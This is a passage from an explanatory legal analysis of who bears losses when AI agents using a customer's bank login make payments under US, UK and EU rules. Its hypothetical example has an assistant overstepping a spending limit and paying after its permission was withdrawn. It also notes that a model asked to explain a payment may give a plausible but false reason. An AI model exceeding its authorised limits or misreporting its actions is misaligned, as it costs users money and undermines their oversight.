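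### Security and cheap deposits

A Citi spokesperson, whom 송 quotes in translation, said the bank wants customers to understand the risks of sharing their logins as AI tools spread. JPMorgan warned of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Bank of America is working with agent providers to avoid cases where customers can't trace money an agent has moved.

Two practical difficulties support these concerns. An agent that signs in with a customer's password can look just like the customer, and the bank doesn't see the instructions she gave it. The Axios report suggests that banks can sometimes detect agents, since they found some in their customers' accounts. But spotting some automated sessions is much easier than deciding, for every payment, whether a person or a program sent it.

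Critics reply that the banks also have money at stake. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, and the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned in a report that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. According to figures in Albu, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, or 16% of their liabilities. Paying 3% on those balances would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

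The $47 billion is best treated as an upper limit at a 3% rate, because it assumes that banks would have to pay interest on all of those balances. Households need some cash for bills, and part of the money belongs to businesses. If a quarter of the balances began to earn 3%, the cost would be about $12 billion, still a strong reason for banks to be wary of agents.

Critics suspect this motive, and the banks themselves have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-return products. Banks can also present the outflow as a public problem, because they use cheap deposits to fund loans. The Apollo economist similarly argued that widespread use of such agents could affect the wider financial system.

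The restrictions so far fit both explanations, security and keeping deposits. Read-only access prevents an agent from emptying the account, but it also means that when the agent finds a better savings account, the customer has to move the money herself, which many never do. A bank that exempts its own AI tools may do so because it has tested them or because they won't send deposits to a competitor. Once banks can reliably identify agents, security will be a much less convincing reason to refuse to let one prepare a transfer to the customer's own savings account elsewhere, if she approves the transfer herself.

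### What regulators have said

Federal banking agencies have left AI agents out of their guidance, as Pape reported, and have said little else in public about agents in customer accounts. On October 13, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. This suggests a broad concern about AI in banking but doesn't establish a position on who pays when a customer's agent acts without permission.

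According to Albu, the Financial Times cited a person familiar with the discussions who said that Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid rise in customers using agents for transactions. The Fed declined to comment. The newspaper also reported that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorize agents and who is liable when something goes wrong.

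The December 7 PYMNTS article on whether banks are unfairly holding customers liable is also a secondhand account. It describes the scrutiny as reported, not officially announced. It doesn't contradict the earlier story, because a regulator could approve of banks keeping untested agents out and still object when they hold customers liable for the ones that get in.

### What a court or regulator would have to decide

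Four points would settle most disputes over these terms:

- whether an agent's provider is a "person" to whom the customer gave access, which determines who pays when the agent overspends;
- whether that exception ends with the provider or also covers people who steal the login from it;
- whether a bank can make a transfer "authorized" by defining it that way in its terms;
- whether a bank that has received notice gets any time to act before it must bear the losses.

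The CFPB could deal with all four by revising its official interpretations. It could add an example about a customer who gives her password to an AI agent, and another about a thief who copies the password from the provider.

The courts may take longer to give a public answer, because many of these cases may never reach a judge. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and waives the right to bring a class action. Citi's transfer agreement lets either side insist on arbitration. An arbitrator could order a bank to refund one customer's $900, but the decision would usually stay private and wouldn't bind the bank in the next case. Regulators, who aren't parties to these agreements, could challenge a clause under the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices without waiting for a customer to lose money.

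## UK and EU payment rules on withdrawn consent and notice

Under European law, once a customer tells her bank that someone is misusing her login, the bank bears any losses from then on, even if she was careless beforehand. The only exception is for customers who act fraudulently. Banks have much less scope to dispute this than in the US, where they can still argue that they get time to react after a customer calls.

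The rules come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), usually called the second Payment Services Directive, or PSD2. Each EU country implements it through its own law. The UK passed *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017) while it was still a member and has kept most of the wording. Neither text mentions AI agents.

### Giving and withdrawing consent

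A payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. Her consent can cover one payment or a series. If she didn't consent, the payment is unauthorized and the bank must normally refund it. European law has no equivalent of the American exception that makes a customer responsible for payments made by anyone she gave access to.

The payer can withdraw consent to a payment until the order becomes irrevocable, which normally happens when her bank receives it. For a payment with a fixed future date, she has until the end of the previous business day. If an agent schedules a transfer for Friday, she can cancel it until the end of Thursday. She can withdraw consent to a series of payments at any time, and any later payment in the series is then unauthorized.

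Transfer B was waiting in the provider's queue when Maya disconnected her assistant at noon, and the bank didn't receive it until 12:30. She was still in time to withdraw her consent, but she told the provider, not the bank. The directive doesn't specify who must receive a withdrawal. Maya would argue that consent is her decision and that hers ended at noon. The bank would answer that she had agreed to treat a correct sign-in as consent, so a withdrawal has to reach the bank.

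Transfer A raises a similar dispute, because Maya had consented to spending up to 300 a month but the bank did not know about the limit. A British bank could also argue that she gave the assistant apparent authority by handing over her login. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles many disputes between UK customers and banks, has sometimes accepted that argument when a customer shared a card or login with a relative.

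### What changes when the bank has notice

A customer must tell her bank without undue delay when she learns that someone has stolen or misused her "payment instrument." The term covers cards and agreed procedures for ordering payments, such as an online-banking login. The bank must keep a free reporting channel open at all times, stop all use of the instrument once she reports the problem, and give her proof of her report if she asks within 18 months.

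Her share of the loss from unauthorized payments depends on when they happened and how she behaved:

| Situation | What the customer bears |
|---|---|
| Before notice, in the ordinary case | Up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK |
| Before notice, if she couldn't have detected the loss or theft before the payment | Nothing |
| Before notice, if she broke her security duties intentionally or through gross negligence | Everything |
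| After notice | Nothing |
| At any time, if she acted fraudulently | Everything |

The €50 limit is in the directive's Article 74, and the British figure is in regulation 77, *Payer or payee's liability for unauthorised payment transactions*.

Gross negligence no longer counts against the customer once she has notified the bank. Suppose a customer tapes her PIN to her debit card, and a thief withdraws €700 before she calls the bank and €600 two minutes after. She would probably bear the €700, but the bank would bear the €600. The rules give the bank no grace period, so it bears any losses that occur while the block is spreading through its systems, which gives it a good reason to make the block take effect faster. The bank also bears the later losses if the customer couldn't report the theft because its hotline was closed.

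Maya should describe the problem in the terms the law uses, such as "This company still has my login and is using it without my permission, so please block it." That is clearly a report of unauthorized use, whereas "I've stopped using my AI assistant" could sound like a change of preference.

To recover earlier payments, the customer must report them without undue delay and within 13 months. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Veracash* (2025) that a customer who knows of a payment but delays reporting it can lose her refund even within the 13 months. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank claims that she authorized the payment, it must prove that, and a record of a correct sign-in isn't necessarily enough.

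A bank can't contract out of these protections when its customer is a consumer. A term like Citi's, which treats everything an outside agent does as authorized, would therefore be hard to enforce against consumers in Europe too. Larger businesses can agree to give up several of these rights, including the limit on their losses after notice. In the UK, charities with an annual income below £1 million and businesses with fewer than ten staff and a small turnover have the same protection as consumers. Any other company that lets an AI agent use its account should check whether its bank's terms still make the bank bear losses after notice.

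### Strong customer authentication

European banks must usually apply strong customer authentication when a customer signs in to her account or orders an electronic payment. This requires at least two of three kinds of proof: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval must also be tied to the amount and the payee, so a code for sending €400 to a landlord can't authorise a payment of €900 to somebody else.

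According to the law firm Ashurst, the requirement also applies when an AI agent initiates a payment for the payer. Banks may skip the check for some payments, including very small ones and those to payees the customer has marked as trusted.

If the law required strong authentication and the bank didn't ask for it, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorized payment unless she acted fraudulently. The EU directive's wording is broad enough to also protect her when the bank relied on an exemption. The British wording covers only cases where the law required strong authentication.

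Maya gave her assistant only a username and password, so a European bank that applied the check would have stopped it at the sign-in page. There are three main ways the transfers could still have gone through:

- Maya approved them on her phone. She would then have seen the €400 and the payee for transfer A, and would find it very hard to say she hadn't consented. She could have refused B and C.
- The assistant could read the bank's codes, for instance because she had connected it to her text messages. The dispute would then be about her consent and her carelessness.
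- The bank didn't require the check. If the transfers were unauthorized, it would probably have to refund all of them in full.

### Whether sharing a login is gross negligence

Gross negligence means much more than an ordinary lapse. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises payment firms, describes it as a very significant degree of carelessness. The standard EU example is keeping a PIN beside the card, where a thief can easily read it. Typing a password into an established company's app is less reckless, since the company presumably tries to keep the password secret.

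The bank may do better by arguing that Maya broke her duties intentionally, since she shared the password on purpose. She would answer that her duty was to take reasonable steps to keep it safe, and that she expected the provider to protect it. That answer would be less convincing if the bank had warned her not to give her login to AI agents.

Giving an agent access to the second factor matters more than giving it a password. Someone who shares only a password still has to approve payments, but someone who also lets the agent read her security codes has removed the main protection against its mistakes. A court could reasonably call the first person careless and the second grossly negligent, but the bank would have to prove gross negligence in either case.

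### Using a licensed payment service

Customers can avoid most of this problem by using a payment initiation service, a licensed company that asks a customer's bank to make a payment from her account at her request. The service identifies itself to the bank, so the bank can tell its requests from the customer's own and block it without suspending her login. Under PSD2, banks also shouldn't write security terms that prevent customers from using these services. Using one as intended therefore shouldn't count as gross negligence, even if the service is an AI agent.

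According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an agent provider may need a license if its software can initiate payments for customers, but may not if the software only stores card details or passes them to merchants. Maya's provider sends bank transfers, so it could be breaking the law if it operates without a license. That alone wouldn't make her transfers unauthorized.

If a licensed service makes an unauthorized payment, the customer's bank must still refund her first, but it can then recover the money from the service if the service was at fault. The service has to prove that the payment was authorized and that nothing went wrong in its part of the process.

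The disadvantage is that the customer can't revoke an order once she has consented to the service initiating it, even if her bank hasn't received it yet. If Maya had specifically approved the €250 payment in transfer B, disconnecting at noon would have been too late. If she had only given the assistant general permission to pay her bills, she could argue that she never consented to this payment and had ended the permission before the assistant acted on it.

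### What Maya would lose on A, B and C

Suppose the three transfers were for the same numbers of euros or pounds, and the assistant passed the bank's checks by reading codes it could access.

| Transfer | Maya's loss on the favorable reading | Maya's loss on the unfavorable reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | At most €50 or £35 for A and B together | €400 or £400 |
| B | Included in the figure for A | €250 or £250 |
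| C | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total | At most €50 or £35 | €650 or £650 |

On the reading that favors Maya, A was unauthorized because it broke her limit, B was unauthorized because she had withdrawn her consent, and sharing her login wasn't gross negligence. The bank would bear at least €1,500 or £1,515. Maya might not owe the €50 or £35 either, because that share applies only to a lost, stolen or misappropriated payment instrument, and she had shared her login willingly.

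Maya could lose €650 in two ways. A court could treat the assistant's correct sign-in as her consent, or it could find the transfers unauthorized but hold her responsible for sharing her sign-in details intentionally or with gross negligence.

A court could also treat the two transfers separately. Maya has a stronger claim on B because she had withdrawn all permission by then. At the time of A, she still wanted the assistant to make payments and had never told the bank about her limit. If she lost on A and won on B, she would bear at most €450 or £435.

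The bank should bear the loss from transfer C on both readings. She notified it by phone at 13:00 that a sign-in by the assistant no longer showed her consent, and carelessness before that call doesn't make her liable for transfers after it. She would risk losing the 900 only if her message was too vague to count as a report of unauthorized use.

### When a fraudster deceives the agent

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Such frauds are called authorized push payment scams because the customer makes the transfer herself, so she can't claim it was unauthorized. The Payment Systems Regulator's scheme covers transfers between UK accounts through Faster Payments, the system behind most everyday online transfers, and CHAPS, which handles many large ones. It doesn't cover card payments or transfers abroad.

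The scheme began with a maximum of £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank pays her and then recovers half from the firm that received the money. The bank may deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a claim if the victim was grossly negligent. It can do neither if she was a vulnerable customer whose circumstances made her less able to protect herself. On a £2,000 claim with the full deduction, the victim receives £1,900 and each firm pays £950. The bank normally has five business days to pay, but can take up to 35 if it needs more information.

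Transfers A, B and C fall outside the scheme because no fraudster was involved. It is less clear whether the scheme applies when a fraudster deceives an AI agent. Suppose a criminal sends a fake invoice in the name of a customer's landlord, and her agent pays £2,000 to the criminal's account. If she read the invoice and approved the payment, she has an ordinary claim. If only the agent read it, her bank could object that the scheme covers deceived consumers and that nobody deceived her.

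She could reply that deceiving the agent she relied on amounts to deceiving her. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the regulator to set up the scheme, refers more broadly to payments that follow "fraud or dishonesty" and doesn't require that a human be deceived. So the regulator could probably cover deceived agents by changing its rules, without new legislation.

Without such a change, the customer could get nothing back under either set of rules. The bank might refuse an ordinary refund because she had authorized her agent to pay the rent, and refuse reimbursement because she wasn't the person deceived. She should claim on both grounds: that she never consented to pay this recipient and, if the bank decides that she did, that a fraudster obtained her consent by deceiving her agent.

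The scheme may also change. Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026) lists a roadmap on these scams among the summer's developments. The UK government's *A Streamlined Approach to Payment Systems Regulation* (2026) also sets out plans to abolish the Payment Systems Regulator and transfer its work to the FCA.

### The new EU regulation

The EU is replacing most of these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member country. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, and a European Parliament committee approved it by 50 votes to 2 the following May (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026. When Berryman wrote *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) a few days later, Parliament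 still had to vote, so the regulation was not yet law.

Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which happens 20 days after publication. If the EU published it on January 15, 2027, banks would have to follow most of it from November 4, 2028. The compromise text, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would make several changes that matter for AI agents:

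| Subject | PSD2 | New regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by an outsider without the customer's consent | Unauthorized under the general rule on consent | Expressly unauthorized |
| Deadline for reporting a payment | 13 months | 18 months |
| When the bank may delay a refund to investigate | If it suspects the customer of fraud | Also if it has good reason to suspect gross negligence; it then has 15 business days to decide |
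| Loss when a bank uses an exemption from strong authentication | Open to argument | The customer bears nothing unless she acted fraudulently |
| Spending limits | The bank and the customer may agree on them | The bank must offer them |

The express rule on outsiders would help Maya with transfer B, because the provider sent it after she had withdrawn her consent. However, the bank could argue that the assistant was her own tool and that no outsider was therefore involved.

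Spending limits would become more reliable. A customer could set a limit per payment or per period, and the bank would have to refuse any payment above it. An increase made online would normally take effect only after four hours, and the bank would have to alert the customer immediately. This would prevent an agent with the customer's login from raising the limit and emptying the account within minutes. The customer could shorten or remove the delay, but that change would also be delayed.

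Banks would also have to provide a dashboard listing the licensed services with continuing access to a customer's account. The customer could cut off one or all of them at any time, free of charge, and restore access within 48 hours, so she could use the dashboard to freeze access as well as revoke it. The bank would have to tell the service without undue delay, and the service would have to stop using her data. But an agent that signs in with a shared password wouldn't appear on the dashboard, so a customer who relied on it could wrongly believe she had cut off all access.

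The regulation would also require refunds for consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. As in the UK scheme, the rule refers to a consumer who was manipulated, so it may not help someone whose agent acted on a fake bank message that she never saw.

### What the authorities said in 2026

In its *Modernising payment services regulation consultation*, which ran from July to October 6, 2026, the UK government acknowledged that the 2017 regulations predate AI agents and may not fully accommodate them. It asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorized payments need updating, and which of the EU's reforms the UK should copy. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the government's plan for AI in financial services also treats uncertainty about liability, consent and fraud as a significant barrier to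 adoption.

One proposal in the consultation would require banks to let a licensed payment service register a customer's mandate for a series of payments that can vary in amount and timing. The government presents this as a way to develop open banking, but it could also make agents easier to control. If the mandate included a spending limit and the customer could cancel it at the bank, she wouldn't have to rely on the agent's provider to stop the payments.

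The law firm Pinsent Masons expects the Mills review of AI in financial services to lead the FCA to examine the limits of its powers, and the FCA may reconsider which AI companies it regulates. The firm also expects new rules on how customers authorize payments by agents. Freshfields (2026) points out that banks must work out whether they can check an agent's payments against the payer's instructions.

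The new EU regulation's main provisions on consent, notice and liability don't mention AI agents. Its introduction encourages the European Banking Authority to issue guidelines on gross negligence, because countries interpret the term so differently. The authority could use them to say whether a customer is grossly negligent if she shares a password with an AI agent, and whether also letting the agent read her security codes would matter.

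## Recovering a loss: evidence and others who may have to pay

Maya told her bank at 13:00 on Monday that the assistant had lost its authority, two hours before the bank let transfer C through. If the bank's call log had no entry before 15:05, she could lose $900 that the bank should otherwise refund. Her phone would show the time and length of her call, but not what she said. Disputes like hers often depend on such records, and other companies hold most of them.

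### Six questions, in order

A bank, court or arbitrator can decide most disputes over an agent's payment by working through six questions.

| Question | Record that helps to answer it | Who holds it | Who usually has to prove the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the principal allow? | Permission screen, signed mandate, typed instructions | The provider; also the bank for a token, or the wallet and merchant for a mandate | Whoever relies on the permission, such as the bank or the merchant |
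| Did the payment fall within it? | Agent log, order details, payment record | The provider, the merchant and the bank | The bank in a refund dispute; the customer in a claim against the provider |
| When did she withdraw permission? | Revocation receipt or disconnect confirmation | The provider or the issuer, and the customer if she kept a copy | The customer |
| Who knew, and when? | Bank call log, secure message, e-mail to the merchant | The bank or the merchant, and the customer | The customer, who has to show that she gave notice |
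| Did the bank or merchant make any check it had to make? | Sign-in record, security-code record, reply to a status check | The bank, the merchant or the issuer | The company that relies on the check |
| Can anyone still recall the money? | Payment status | The bank | Nobody; the bank can look it up |

In practice, a customer should urgently ask whether the payment can be cancelled or recalled, before arguing about the agent's authority. A pending payment may take one phone call to cancel, but the money from a completed instant transfer normally comes back only if the recipient agrees.

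The burden of proof affects the result most when records are missing. In a refund dispute over a personal account, the bank bears the burden, although in the US it can often meet it by proving that the customer shared her login. A shop that wants to hold a customer to an order has to show that the order was hers. In a claim against the agent's provider, the customer generally has to prove everything, even though the provider has the best records.

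She should therefore save a screenshot of the permission screen before she disconnects the agent, because disconnecting it may also remove the page that lists what it could do. She should export the chat that contains her instructions, keep the confirmation that the agent was disconnected, and ask the provider in writing to preserve its logs. In the UK and the EU, she can also demand a copy of her personal data, normally due within a month. That copy should cover much of what the agent did in her name.

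The log for a queued payment should record both when the agent created the job and when the payment left. Suppose the assistant created transfer B at 08:00 on Monday and the queue sent it at 12:30. A provider that produced only the 08:00 time could make B look like a payment that Maya had still permitted. The agent's explanation is much weaker evidence than the log, because a language model asked why it made a payment can produce a plausible reason unrelated to the actual cause.

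GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees the identification codes companies use in financial markets, argues that agent payments need new law less than they need technical ways to apply established legal principles. That seems right for most of these questions. But better records wouldn't settle whether an agent's provider is a "person" to whom a US customer gave access, because that is a dispute about what the law means.

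### What the bank can't see

Panelists at The Clearing House's annual conference in November 2026 discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software. PYMNTS noted that a bank may see only what the agent spent. In transfer A, Maya's bank saw the right password, a payee and the $400 amount. Her $300 limit was in a chat on the provider's servers, so the bank's records would not distinguish A from a payment she had asked for.

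The panel also heard that a shopping task could give software access to more of an account than the purchase requires. This makes the sign-in record even less informative, since it shows everything the agent could do but not which part the customer wanted done. Two industry leaders said at a banking conference in June that banks didn't build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer (Pape, 2026, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*).

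Signed mandates and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent records would fill part of the gap. According to *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), when an agent buys something on its own, the payment network receives the part of the Verifiable Intent record with the final payment details, and the merchant receives the part with the final order details. Each can check its own part against the customer's conditions without seeing the rest.

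This protects the customer's privacy, but it also splits the evidence between two records. Suppose she asks the agent for black running shoes for at most $150, and it buys brown ones for $140. The payment record shows a purchase within the limit, and only the order record shows the wrong color. Whoever decides the dispute needs both records. A revocation would still need its own dated record.

### What six banks asked for

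On September 22, 2026, six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, New Zealand's ASB and Commonwealth Bank of Australia) published principles for shopping by AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), their main request on evidence is that each transaction should carry an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority she gave, and what happened before and after payment.

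The banks also plan to discuss other proposals with policymakers, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), which carries a Reuters report:

- Companies would have to disclose when an AI agent is involved in a transaction.
- Agents' decisions would be more transparent.
- Safeguards would protect customers' data.
- Consumers and merchants could choose which AI shopping services they use, and the services would work with one another.

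The banks reported that customers were keen on shopping agents but unsure whether they would be protected or "who they will need to go to if things go wrong." The banks also warned that an agent might type a customer's card details directly into websites, or steer her toward a payment method with weaker protection. The payment method could determine whether she recovers any of a loss. If an agent pays for a faulty $150 lamp by bank transfer because the shop offers a 2% discount, she saves $3 and gives up the right to dispute a card charge.

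An audit trail would help honest customers as well as banks, especially if it recorded when customers withdrew an agent's authority as well as when they granted it. But it would also show banks in detail what people ask their assistants to do, including requests for medicines or legal help. A sensible version would leave the full record with the provider or wallet, which would release the relevant part only in a dispute. Mandatory disclosure would also make it easier for a bank to block its competitors' agents, so banks have a commercial interest in some of these proposals.

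Banks may have to adapt to systems that other companies design. Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that financial technology and payment companies were already moving ahead when the banks called for standards.

### Claims against the agent provider

On the most likely reading of US law, Maya's bank refunds transfer C and she loses $650 on A and B. The provider is the obvious company to pursue for that money, since its software exceeded her limit and then made a payment after she had disconnected it. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. No general US rule requires this yet, so the customer has to find a legal basis for her claim.

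The provider's terms of service are the first obstacle. Software companies commonly disclaim responsibility for errors and cap what they owe, often at the greater of $100 or the fees the customer paid over the past year. If Maya has paid $20 a month for the past year, such a cap would limit her to $240, leaving her $410 short. Many terms also require arbitration, but often with an exception for small-claims court, which suits a claim of this size.

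A liability cap isn't always enforceable. Many US courts refuse to apply one to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, which could include knowingly selling a disconnect button that left queued payments running. In the UK, a provider can't exclude liability to a consumer for failing to provide a service with reasonable care and skill, and any cap has to be fair. A cap also couldn't reduce a claim under the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act if the provider counted as a financial institution under it.

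Maya's best claim for transfer B is probably that the provider broke a promise to stop. Suppose the app told her at noon, "Your assistant can no longer make payments." The $250 payment at 12:30 made that statement false and directly caused her loss. She would need a copy of the message, proof of when she pressed the button, and the bank's record of the transfer. If the app had promised only to start no new tasks, the provider could answer that B was an old one.

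**Breach of an agent's duties.** If the provider is legally Maya's agent, its duty to follow her instructions would support a claim for A as well as B. The provider would argue that it only supplied a tool, and its terms may expressly deny any agency relationship.

To win a negligence claim, Maya would have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. Failing to check for a cancellation before sending a queued payment looks careless, because the check is simple and the danger is obvious. But US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when a contract already governs the relationship, so a customer with a convincing case that the provider was careless may still have to rely on the contract.

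**Product liability** law makes producers pay for harm from defective products, usually without proof of carelessness, but it seldom helps recover purely financial losses. US courts generally reserve it for injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, and they disagree about whether software is a product. The EU's revised rules, which apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly include software. They cover injury, property damage and the loss of personal data, but not a purely financial loss such as an unwanted bank transfer.

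A brokerage that runs an agent for its customers may also face pressure from its regulator. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, told firms to scrutinize agents that may act beyond a user's "actual or intended scope and authority." That warning doesn't itself entitle a customer to compensation, but a firm that ignored it would find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care.

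Maya can't recover the same loss twice. Once the bank refunds the $900 for transfer C, any claim for that money would be the bank's to pursue. A US bank may struggle to recover it from the provider if the two have no contract.

### The merchant, through a chargeback

A chargeback can help with order D but not with the bank transfers. After Maya's card issuer credits her $150 and passes the loss back to the merchant, the merchant can contest the decision by sending evidence. If the two sides still disagree, the card network can decide.

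In an ordinary dispute, a merchant might show that the order came from the customer's usual account and went to her usual address. That evidence is less useful when an agent places the order, because order D would look genuine whether or not Maya still wanted the assistant to shop. Her e-mail is much better evidence because it shows what she had told the merchant before it shipped the lamp. The merchant will probably lose the $150 and may owe its payment processor a fee, but it should get the lamp back.

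The whole industry has trouble recognizing these orders. Digital Transactions (2026) reports that the problem was a major topic at the US Payments Forum's March conference, along with how to establish who is responsible when a transaction goes wrong. In *2026: The Year of the AI Agent Buying Spree*, a presentation for a merchants' association, Ben-Ami and Kaur (2026) argue that honest mistakes, confused cardholders and buyer's remorse are a bigger problem than traditional fraud.

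Suppose a customer asks her agent for a steel lamp, but the agent orders a brass one and the merchant delivers it as ordered. The merchant has a strong argument that the purchase was authorized and that the lamp matched its description, though the customer may reply that she never accepted it. If she loses, she can use the shop's returns policy or pursue the agent's provider. Making the merchant pay would be hard to justify, because it had no way to know that she wanted steel.

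### American Express's cover for agent errors

On April 14, 2026, American Express promised to cover mistakes of this kind when it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, along with tools for companies that build shopping agents. Fortune (2026) described the cover as protection for erroneous purchases by registered agents, and noted that relatively few people had adopted shopping agents so far.

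American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions:

- The cardholder authorized the agent to make a purchase.
- The agent is registered with American Express.
- The agent sent American Express the customer's "authenticated purchase intent," a verified record of what she wanted.
- The customer is eligible, and the charge relates to an error by the agent.

The company said it would do this "in the future." At the time, its technical specification for registering agents was still under development, and a public list of registered agents was "coming soon." Before relying on the cover, a cardholder should therefore check that it has started and that her agent is on the list.

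Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the example of a user who asks for a "quiet hotel room under $250" and gets one beside a busy street. She authorized the purchase, but it wasn't what she intended. Her claim would depend heavily on the record of her request. If the agent had sent American Express only "hotel room under $250," the record would show no mistake. American Express seems to expect disputes to depend on such records, since The Paypers lists support for disputes among the purposes of the company's tool for capturing customers' intent.

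The cover wouldn't help Maya with A, B or C, which were bank transfers, or with D unless she had used an eligible American Express card and a registered agent. It also doesn't suit revocation well, because its first condition is that the cardholder authorized the agent. Someone who has dismissed her agent and told the card issuer would do better to report a later charge as unauthorized. That claim rests on federal law, whether or not the agent was registered.

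### The Agentic Risk Standard

Hua and colleagues propose a more general form of protection, the Agentic Risk Standard. It combines escrow, in which a third party holds money until agreed conditions are met, with underwriting, in which a company accepts a risk for a premium. The team included researchers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia and Stanford, and staff of two startups. One of the startups, t54.ai, hosts the code.

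The standard distinguishes two kinds of job. If an agent only produces something, such as a slide deck, the user risks only the fee, so escrow is enough. If the agent must handle the user's money before anyone can check the result, the user can also buy cover for that money. The company providing the agent may have to put up collateral, which it loses if the agent fails in a way the agreement covers.

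The paper's running example is a currency exchange:

1. A user named Andy wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars and offers a $0.50 fee. The agent company asks for $2, and Andy accepts.
2. Both sides sign the agreement, and the $2 goes into escrow.
3. An underwriter offers cover for a premium of $0.20 if the agent company posts $1 of collateral. Andy pays and the company posts it.
4. The system releases the $10. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
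5. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If everything is in order, the company receives its fee and gets its collateral back.

Now suppose the agent sends the $10 to the wrong account and nobody can recover it. The evaluator records a failure that the agreement covers, and escrow returns Andy's $2 fee. He files a claim with the receipt as evidence. The underwriter pays his loss or the limit of his cover, whichever is smaller, and the $1 of collateral goes toward that payment. The paper's example doesn't set a limit, so the table shows two possible ones:

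| How the $10 loss is divided | $10 limit | $6 limit | No cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andy | $0.20 | $4.20 | $10.00 |
| Agent company | $1.00 | $1.00 | Nothing |
| Underwriter | $8.80 | $4.80 | Nothing |

Andy's share includes the premium, and the underwriter's share is what it pays out minus the premium and collateral. The company also receives no fee in any of the three cases. With a $10 limit, the underwriter breaks even only if about one job in 45 fails, because each failure costs it $9 and each premium is $0.20.

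Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a computer simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. They warned that they had not matched the figures to real markets. At that failure rate, a fair premium for Andy's cover would be about $1.35. In the simulation, users bought cover if they thought it was worth the price, and agent companies became less willing to take part as the collateral rose.

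| Underwriter's markup over expected claims | Jobs for which users chose cover | Reduction in users' losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 61% |
| 100% | 13% | 24% |

The underwriter finished $1,412 in debt with no markup and $3,419 ahead with a 10% markup. When it failed to recognize any risky job, its premiums fell to zero under the paper's formula, 82% of users chose cover, and it lost $67,483. The researchers conclude that estimating risk is the bottleneck. Underwriters have little history to work from when new agents do unfamiliar jobs.

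The 61% figure overstates the scheme's benefit because the simulation's measure of users' losses leaves out the premiums they paid. Cover can still be worth buying for someone who couldn't afford a large loss, but on average users would pay for much of their own compensation. Some of the improvement also came from jobs that never happened because the agent company refused to post collateral, and some of those jobs would presumably have succeeded.

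Banks already have to refund many payments that agents make without authority, so Lichtenberg goes too far in introducing the standard with the claim that nobody currently has to repay a user whose agent loses her money. The standard would be most useful where the refund rules give no protection, such as when an agent follows its instructions but does the job badly.

The system would need some additions to deal with revocation. When one assistant hires another company's agent, the system can release the money once the assistant and the underwriter approve, without another signature from the human. If Andy dismissed his assistant after paying the premium, the assistant and the underwriter could still release his $10. To prevent that, he would have to cancel the job before the release, and the agreement would have to let him. The agreement should also list a payment after revocation among the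 failures the underwriter covers.

### The four transactions under each set of rules

The table applies if the transfers didn't benefit Maya, the assistant passed the bank's security checks, and she rejects the lamp. In the business column, a small company takes her place and sends its bank a written instruction at 13:00. The figures exclude anything she might recover from the provider.

| | Agency and contract law | US personal account or credit card | US business account | UK and EU rules |
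|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $400, over the limit | The assistant exceeded its actual authority | Maya probably pays | The company probably pays | Disputed between Maya and the bank |
| B: $250, after she told the provider | Actual authority had ended | Maya probably pays | The company probably pays | Disputed, but Maya's case is stronger than on A |
| C: $900, after she told the bank | Actual authority had ended, and the bank knew | The bank pays | The bank probably pays | The bank pays |
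| D: $150, shipped after her e-mail | No contract if the shop accepted the order after the e-mail, including by shipping | The merchant probably pays, through a chargeback | Article 4A doesn't cover card purchases | Maya can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery |
| Principal's loss on A, B and C | Depends on the payment rules | Probably $650 | Probably $650 | From at most €50 or £35 up to €650 or £650 |

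## Making counterparties pay when they ignore a revocation

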